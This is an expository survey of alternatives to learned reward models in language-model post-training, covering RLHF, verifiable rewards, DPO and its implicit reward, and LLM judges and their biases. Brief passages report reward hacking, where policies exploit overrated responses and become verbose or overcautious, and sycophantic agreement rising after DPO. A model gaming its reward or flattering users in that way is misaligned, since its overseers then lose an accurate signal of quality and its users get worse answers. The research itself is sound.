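# Alternatives to learned reward models for aligning language models, including eliciting latent knowledge

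## What does a reward model do, and what would it mean to replace one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how well people would like that response. Companies that build chatbots train their language models to write responses that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is expensive and has some well-known failures, so researchers have looked for ways to leave the reward model out. Many of their proposals are based on the idea that, before a language model trains on any human preferences, it has already learned most of what it could learn from a reward model.

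### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result, called a pretrained model or base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, added George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the correct name, and the difference in what followed came from post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

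The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts, on the order of ten thousand of them, and developers train the base model to reproduce these. The objective is the one from pretraining, applied to a narrower set of texts:

minimise −log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the language model viewed as choosing outputs.

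Written demonstrations are costly to collect, and qualities such as tone or safety rarely have a single correct response to imitate, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so in the second step annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the survey's example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the longer reply. Two responses with such a label make up a preference pair.

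To build the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single score, r(x, y). They then need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, which had a predicted probability of 0.27. If the annotator chose B, training would raise B's score relative to A's.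 Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results as 2.0 and 1.0. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can identify only differences between scores, so a score of 2.0 alone does not mean that a response is good.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has two parts:

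maximise (average of r(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, as the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. With β at 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes a penalty of 0.23. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how far it can change to increase reward.

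### Why people want to do without this stage

One reason is cost. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for a label from a strong AI model. Even a smaller contract with a data vendor can cost about half a million dollars.

A more basic problem is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This can happen because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how the score and the real quality of responses usually improve together early in training. Later the score keeps rising while quality falls, because the policy has found responses that the reward model overrates. Commonly, the reward model gives longer answers higher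 scores even when they are no more helpful, which makes the policy long-winded. Excessive caution can arise in the same way. Lambert reproduces an early Anthropic experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

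The KL penalty limits the damage, but Miao and colleagues argue that it also rules out changes that would have been real improvements. Removing the reward model would not necessarily remove the problem, since whatever score replaces it is also a proxy, and a policy may learn to exploit that score.

The remaining difficulty is with tasks that people cannot judge. If raters cannot tell which of two answers is right, the reward model will learn their mistakes from their labels. Deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text is one such task. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites several studies in which readers did little better than chance, partly because they took first-person pronouns and personal anecdotes as signs of a human author. People who often use language models to write seem to do much better. A reward model fitted to the average reader's judgements would presumably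 learn to rely on the same cues. Researchers who study latent knowledge, which is information that a model has encoded but does not necessarily state, hope that the model contains a better answer than its raters could give.

### Three meanings of "replace"

A claim to have replaced the reward model can mean at least three things. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, helps distinguish them by treating where a reward comes from as a separate question from whether anyone trains a dedicated model to produce it.

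The weakest claim to have replaced a reward model is that there is no separate reward network. Direct preference optimization, for instance, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but people still have to supply the pairs. A different claim is that there are no human preference labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model picks the better response in each pair, and developers then often train an ordinary reward model on its choices. The most ambitious claim is that nobody trains a judge. The score might come from prompting an existing model, or from an endogenous reward, which researchers compute from a model's own logits (its raw scores for every possible next token).

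These claims concern different problems. Dropping the separate network simplifies the engineering but doesn't reduce the cost of human labels. AI labels are cheap, but a policy can still hack a reward model trained on them. For tasks beyond the raters' ability, any method that learns from the raters' choices inherits their errors, with or without a separate reward model.

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often do the reward model's job. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. For example, the policy gets the reward if it answers 77 when asked for the sum of the primes below 20, or if a function it writes passes a set of tests. Lambert reports that most such training uses no learned reward model, and that many developers also drop the KL penalty because these checks are harder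 to exploit. But no program can check whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful. Developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, but a language model must then decide whether the response meets them, so the reward again depends on a model's judgment. Even for DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that popularised RLVR, the final training stage combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models.

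### How much does pretraining already supply?

The case for doing without a reward model relies on a broader view of post-training. The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from a 2023 paper on LIMA, a base model fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples. The hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with users. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that post-training cannot elicit an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining.

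Some of the best evidence comes from drawing many samples from each model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. The RLVR models did better with one sample, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 elementary problems that it solved less than 5% of the time and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

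*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a test for comparing base and aligned models token by token. At each position in an aligned model's answer, the test checks how highly the base model ranks the token that the aligned model chose. The position is unshifted if that token is also the base model's first choice, and shifted if it falls outside the base model's top three. Using the same approach, *Nudging* (2024) found that the two models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. On reasoning and mathematics problems, *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted after supervised fine-tuning. The changes after reinforcement learning were much smaller.

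*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, tested whether the few changed tokens matter. In one RLVR model, the next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions; in another, at more than 98%. Inserting a small share of tokens from the RLVR model as the base model wrote raised the base model's accuracy towards that of the RLVR model. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the RLVR model's responses lowered its accuracy to the base level.

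These results support less than they first appear to. Changing a small share of tokens can change behaviour substantially. At 5.5%, an answer of 200 tokens contains about eleven shifted positions, and one of them may decide whether the answer is right. The comparisons also give the base model the trained model's text up to each position, so they do not show that the base model would have produced that text unaided. Pass@k relies on an outside checker to find the one good response among 128. Picking out that response is a reward model's job, and a base model that occasionally produces a correct answer may still be unable to recognise it.

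It is also unclear how firm the ceiling is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation for the pass@k results. If none of the sampled responses to a problem is correct, standard RLVR has no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum of problems can get a model past this limit. Yue and colleagues themselves found that training on a stronger model's outputs can add new patterns of reasoning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning as secondary, because either can merely make existing behaviour more likely, and good enough demonstrations can teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself.

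Lambert is sympathetic to the idea that post-training draws out what a base model contains, but considers the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. A few thousand examples can change a model's style, but harder skills take far more training, and the share of computing that developers use for reinforcement learning has been growing. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. It measures how long a program must be to get strong performance out of a given model. Pretrained models can reach that performance, but post-trained ones reach it with far shorter programs. On this account, the ability is largely present after pretraining, but drawing it out may take considerable work.

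### Why a post-trained model cannot settle the question

Suppose a researcher asks a finished assistant which of two answers is better, and its choices match people's. The researcher didn't train a reward model or collect new labels, but the assistant had already been trained on preference data, often a lot of it. The Tülu 3 recipe, for example, used about a million preference pairs. The match could come from pretraining, from the preference data, or from both, and the experiment can't show which.

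Laubrock shows how much post-training can change a model's judgements. He tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, comparing each model's answers with those of linear probes, which are small classifiers he trained on the model's internal activations. The probes scored at or near the maximum for every model when judging whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Several base models still answered poorly, but post-training fixed their answers, so testing only the post-trained models would have missed the failure.

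By contrast, post-training on average made answers worse at distinguishing German texts written by humans from those written by AI. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. If 2,000 labels can change a model's judgements this much, a million preference pairs could plausibly account for much of an assistant's apparent taste.

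The obvious remedy is to run the same test on the base model, but researchers don't always do this. In the programming experiments by Yue and colleagues, for example, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so we can learn little about pretraining alone from those results. Base models are also hard to test. Without worked examples in the prompt, they often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses, so a poor score may reflect the format of the question more than a lack of knowledge.

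## Does training directly on preferences remove the reward model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a reward network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a simple classification loss can optimize the same objective as RLHF. Developers of open models still use DPO, and both *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe a DPO stage. The policy that DPO produces itself contains a reward model.

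### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is one average over the policy's own responses:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Rafailov and colleagues begin by solving this problem exactly. Dividing by −β turns it into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)) )

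The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if its values summed to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, each with probability 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy then gives the better response with probability 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 0.5.

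Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 responses of just ten tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Let y_w be the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π* gives the DPO loss:

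−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

This is the usual reward-model loss, with β times a log ratio of probabilities where the score used to be.

Here is the calculation for one invented preference pair, with β at 0.1:

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
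| Rejected | −35 | −38 | −3 | −0.3 |

The difference between the last two figures is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every change is zero and the loss is 0.69. In this example the policy is now equally likely to write either response, but the preferred one's score is 0.5 higher because the scores measure how far training has moved each response's probability from its starting value.

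Each training step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy's scores rank wrongly. The weight for the pair above is 0.38, and it would be 0.62 if the scores were swapped. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### Does the shortcut lose anything?

In theory, training directly on preferences need not remove the reward model, because the policy can represent one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats the log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this log ratio can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury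 and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under idealised assumptions, chiefly that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. A separate reward model also cannot add information missing from the preference pairs.

DPO also did better than RLHF in early experiments. When GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, it chose the DPO model's summary about 61% of the time and the RLHF model's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%.

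Real networks cannot represent every policy, however, and this can lead DPO to favour worse responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise A's score only by lowering B's by the same amount, while C's stays at zero. If most of the training pairs compare A with C, DPO raises A's score, because people usually prefer A to C. This lowers the score of B, the best response, and the average reward falls. A separate reward model could score all three correctly, and optimising the same policy against it would favour B.

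*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in theory, either RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited. It also gives a constructed example in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn a useful reward. In practice, two-stage methods such as RLHF usually beat DPO and similar methods that train only on a fixed dataset, according to the comparisons that Swamy and colleagues cite.

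### The labels remain, and so does over-optimisation

DPO removes the reinforcement learning loop and the need to generate responses during training, but it still needs preference labels. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a person preferred.

Developers can also label pairs without anyone comparing the responses. In delta learning, the label depends only on which model wrote each response. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The reasoning is that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either response. However, the policy may also learn other differences between the two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found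 that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training only on delta-learning pairs produced a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that pairs from one strong and one weak model gave worse results than pairs drawn from many models and judged by a language model.

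A model can supply the preference labels itself. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues derived the labels from the model's own output probabilities under contrasting prompts, then applied DPO. Their labelling method reduced the human labour, since DPO works the same way with any set of pairs.

DPO has no separate reward network for the policy to exploit, but it has a close counterpart to reward hacking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their summaries first improved and then got worse. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The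 training pairs are also fixed, so they do not adapt as the policy changes, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

### How good is the implicit reward?

After DPO, anyone with the trained model π and the reference model π_ref can compute β log(π / π_ref) for a new response. This score is the implicit reward, and it explains the original paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that DPO does not completely eliminate reward modelling. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that the trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. Because the score is a sum over tokens, developers can also use it to reward individual tokens after training only on labels for whole responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) builds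 on this idea.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how well the score generalises. Lin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on one preference dataset and tested how often each gave the preferred response the higher score. On new examples from the same dataset the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, though the implicit model's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The difference also affected later training, when Lin and colleagues used each reward to label fresh responses for two more rounds of DPO. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the language model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward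 and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (ICLR 2026), Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing explicit and implicit reward models that differed only in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model applies one linear layer to the network's hidden representation of the whole response, the list of numbers computed just before the output layer. An implicit one uses the log ratio. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. They repeated this with six instruction-tuned models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy after training on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat.

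| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH, mathematics | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better on chat in every wording, but the implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code, so the implicit reward does not simply generalise worse. The chat results alone do not show that it is more sensitive to wording either, because paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds by between six and seven points, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores more. Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test set changes the wording, since its responses resemble the training responses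 in meaning but use different words.

Their other experiments make a stronger case. After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored about 97% on new examples from it. On the RewardBench mathematics problems, which the researchers treat as a change of wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, close to guessing. In a smaller experiment, models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", to responses that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They were then tested on new phrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

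*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, gives further but weaker evidence. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B after DPO averaged 55.4, compared with 70.0 for an explicit reward model of similar size. The two were trained on different data, so their design may not explain the gap.

### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues explain the reversal by deriving how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of another response. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, that response's score rises if its representation is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually scores higher too.

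For an implicit reward model, the change in a new response's score also depends on which tokens it shares with the training responses. The formula for this change compares each token of the new response with each token of the training responses. A match with the preferred response helps raise the score of a new response with similar meaning, but a mismatch can lower it, particularly when either token would have been likely in the other's place. Training on "yes" can therefore lower the score of "absolutely", even when both express agreement.

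In the simplest case, where every response is a single token, an implicit reward model provably never learns to rank tokens missing from its training data. Training does not change the logits of those tokens, so their log-probabilities all move by the same amount, the differences between their scores stay fixed, and accuracy remains at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones. Real responses are longer and real training changes the representations, but the reversal still appeared in the experiments above, which trained the whole network.

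Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. It can score all correct answers above all incorrect ones by a margin of δ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that chance starts at one in a billion and the margin equals β, it need not exceed about 2.7 in a billion. They therefore reject the rival explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to produce correct answers, which is often harder than checking them. Under that explanation, explicit reward models have the easier task because they only have to check, whereas raising a response's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it.

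Razin and colleagues tested the point on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model with 1 billion parameters told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it failed to generate a single valid route. Swamy and colleagues use this difference in difficulty between checking and generating to explain why RLHF often yields better policies than DPO. Razin and colleagues accept that it may explain the better policies, and dispute only that it explains the difference in reward accuracy.

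### What about models with no preference training?

Lin, Razin and their colleagues fitted every reward they compared to preference pairs, and most of their starting models were already instruction-tuned. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether a base model's own judgements could serve as a reward. Before any preference training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the implicit reward of every response is zero. The explanation for the reversed rankings also depends on how training on one response changes the score of another, so it doesn't apply to a model without such training. A base model's probability for a response depends on its exact wording, so an endogenous reward might also be sensitive to paraphrase, but that needs a separate test.

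Another result from Razin and colleagues suggests that token probabilities are not always a poor basis for a reward. They trained models to answer whether a response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward scored 66.7% on the paraphrased chat responses, close to the explicit models' 68.7%. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8% on the RewardBench mathematics problems, where the implicit reward had scored close to chance.

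## Can a model simply be asked which answer is better?

Razin and colleagues tested the "Yes" reward using models they had trained on labelled responses. A simpler approach, called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM is short for large language model), skips that training and prompts an existing language model with the question. The model's judgments can serve directly as a reward or as labels for preference pairs.

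### Four ways to ask

Suppose someone asks what opportunity cost is. Answer A is "the value of the best alternative you give up", and answer B is "the combined value of all the alternatives you give up". A is right. B makes a common mistake, since a person who spends an evening at a concert could have done only one of the alternatives instead. The table shows invented results for four ways of judging these answers.

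| Form | Instruction to the judge | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical score | Rate this answer from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pairwise choice | Which answer is better? | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "Yes" | Is this answer correct? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Critique and rubric | Explain, then give up to 3 points for correctness and 2 for clarity | 5 | 2 |

The numerical score misses the difference because a five-point scale is coarse. Token probabilities can recover some of it. For example, the judge might give A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and give B a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. It will print 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) computes such an average on a 100-point scale and then converts it back.

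To compare two answers, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask the model in both orders and take the probabilities of the two tokens that name the answers. The 0.75 in the table could be the average of 0.9 with A first and 0.6 with A second. The "Yes" question can be asked about one answer at a time, and a model trained to check answers by generating text in this way is called a generative verifier. A rubric judge writes its reasons before scoring. For example, it might write that B adds up every alternative when only the best one counts.

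Scoring responses and comparing them often give conflicting results. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B do both for the same responses, the results conflicted in 23.3% of cases, including cases where the model gave two responses equal scores but still preferred one. Their method reduced the rate to 14.9%.

Training results also depend on whether the judge chooses between pairs of answers or scores each one individually. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, trained Qwen3-14B on rewards from a prompted Qwen3-32B. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 49.1 to 51.6 when the judge chose between pairs, but fell to 48.4 when it scored answers individually. Individual scoring gave the better result on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

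### From constitutional AI to trained judges

In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which researchers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The list is also a way to state whose values count. A model used these principles to criticise and revise its own responses, and later to choose the better of two responses. Anthropic trained a preference model on those choices and on human labels for helpfulness. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which performed about as well as RLHF in a 2023 study that Wu cites.

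Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, act as their own judges. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores them, and developers then use DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scored response to the lowest-scored one. The updated model writes and judges the responses in the next round. The original version started from a model fine-tuned on human-written examples, including examples of judging.

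Some leading open models are now trained partly with pairwise judging. *Voting with the Graph* gives Moonshot's Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as examples. Many recent judges, however, were specifically trained to judge. One is DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Given a question and some responses, it writes principles suited to the question, criticises each response and scores it from 1 to 10.

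DeepSeek-GRM is a learned reward model that writes an explanation before giving its score, so it may look like a prompted judge. Its developers started with Gemma-2-27B, sampled many critiques, and discarded those whose scores disagreed with the preference labels. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the labelled best response got the highest score and −1 when it didn't. This approach still requires preference labels and a training stage.

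Training also did not give DeepSeek-GRM a clear lead over a strong prompted model. It averaged 69.9% across three reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o with only a prompt and 68.6% for a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same base. Combining 32 judgements, with another trained model to filter out the unreliable ones, raised its average to 72.8%.

Writing good principles without labels was also difficult. On a set of hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct verdicts raised the score to 77.8%, but that filter requires already knowing the correct verdicts.

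### How accurate are prompted judges?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. On MT-Bench, where the labels are expert preferences, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts 84.8% of the time and the older Llama 3.3 70B 84.1%, excluding pairs the experts called ties. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude scored 95.6% and Llama 66.4%. A judge can therefore match expert preferences about as well as a stronger model does and still be much worse at recognising correct answers.

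Agreement of 85% is also less impressive than it sounds, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. The best judge on MT-Bench scored 0.51. Human annotators also disagree with each other, and *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement among them as low as 65.7% on open-ended tasks. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of models that normally think before answering, so those models might do better in ordinary use.

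### The order of the answers

Many judges favour an answer partly because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Asking again in the same order would not reveal the bias, since Qwen's repeated verdicts were almost identical.

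The same judge can be much more biased on one task than on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that study, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them, and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and leaned much less towards the second summary.

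The usual fix is to ask the model with the answers in both orders, then average the probabilities or call a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of model calls, and a tie provides no preference to train on. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that a linear probe on a judge's activations in one order could predict which verdicts would change when the order was reversed. The probe beat simpler predictors for all four judges tested, so developers might be able to make the second call only when the probe predicts a change.

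### Length and formatting

Whether judges appear to favor longer answers depends on how researchers test them. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used one prompt and ordinary pairs, in which quality varies along with length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead made 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long without being better. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues had found correlations close to zero for the same Llama and Gemini models, so a low correlation on ordinary pairs doesn't rule out a preference for padding.

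The preference for formatting was stronger. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a markup for headings and bullet points. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is large enough to matter if a policy trains against such a judge, because adding bullet points is much easier than improving an answer.

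Soumik's most effective fix combined step-by-step reasoning, a rubric with five criteria, and a second verdict with the answers in swapped order. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. These percentages count ties, so they are lower than Norman and colleagues' figures. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not statistically significant. Better overall agreement does not show that the preference for markdown disappeared. Putting both answers in the same format before judging would address that preference more directly.

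### Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have often reported that models prefer their own answers when acting as judges, but a judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Even when its answer is worse, the judge may choose it out of confusion. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by accident.

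To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the judge's inferior answer with a similarly inferior one from another model (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% probability of being better, only 4.9 points more than it gave the substitutes. Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own by 22.9 points. When the researchers applied this check to reproductions of four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce the remaining bias.

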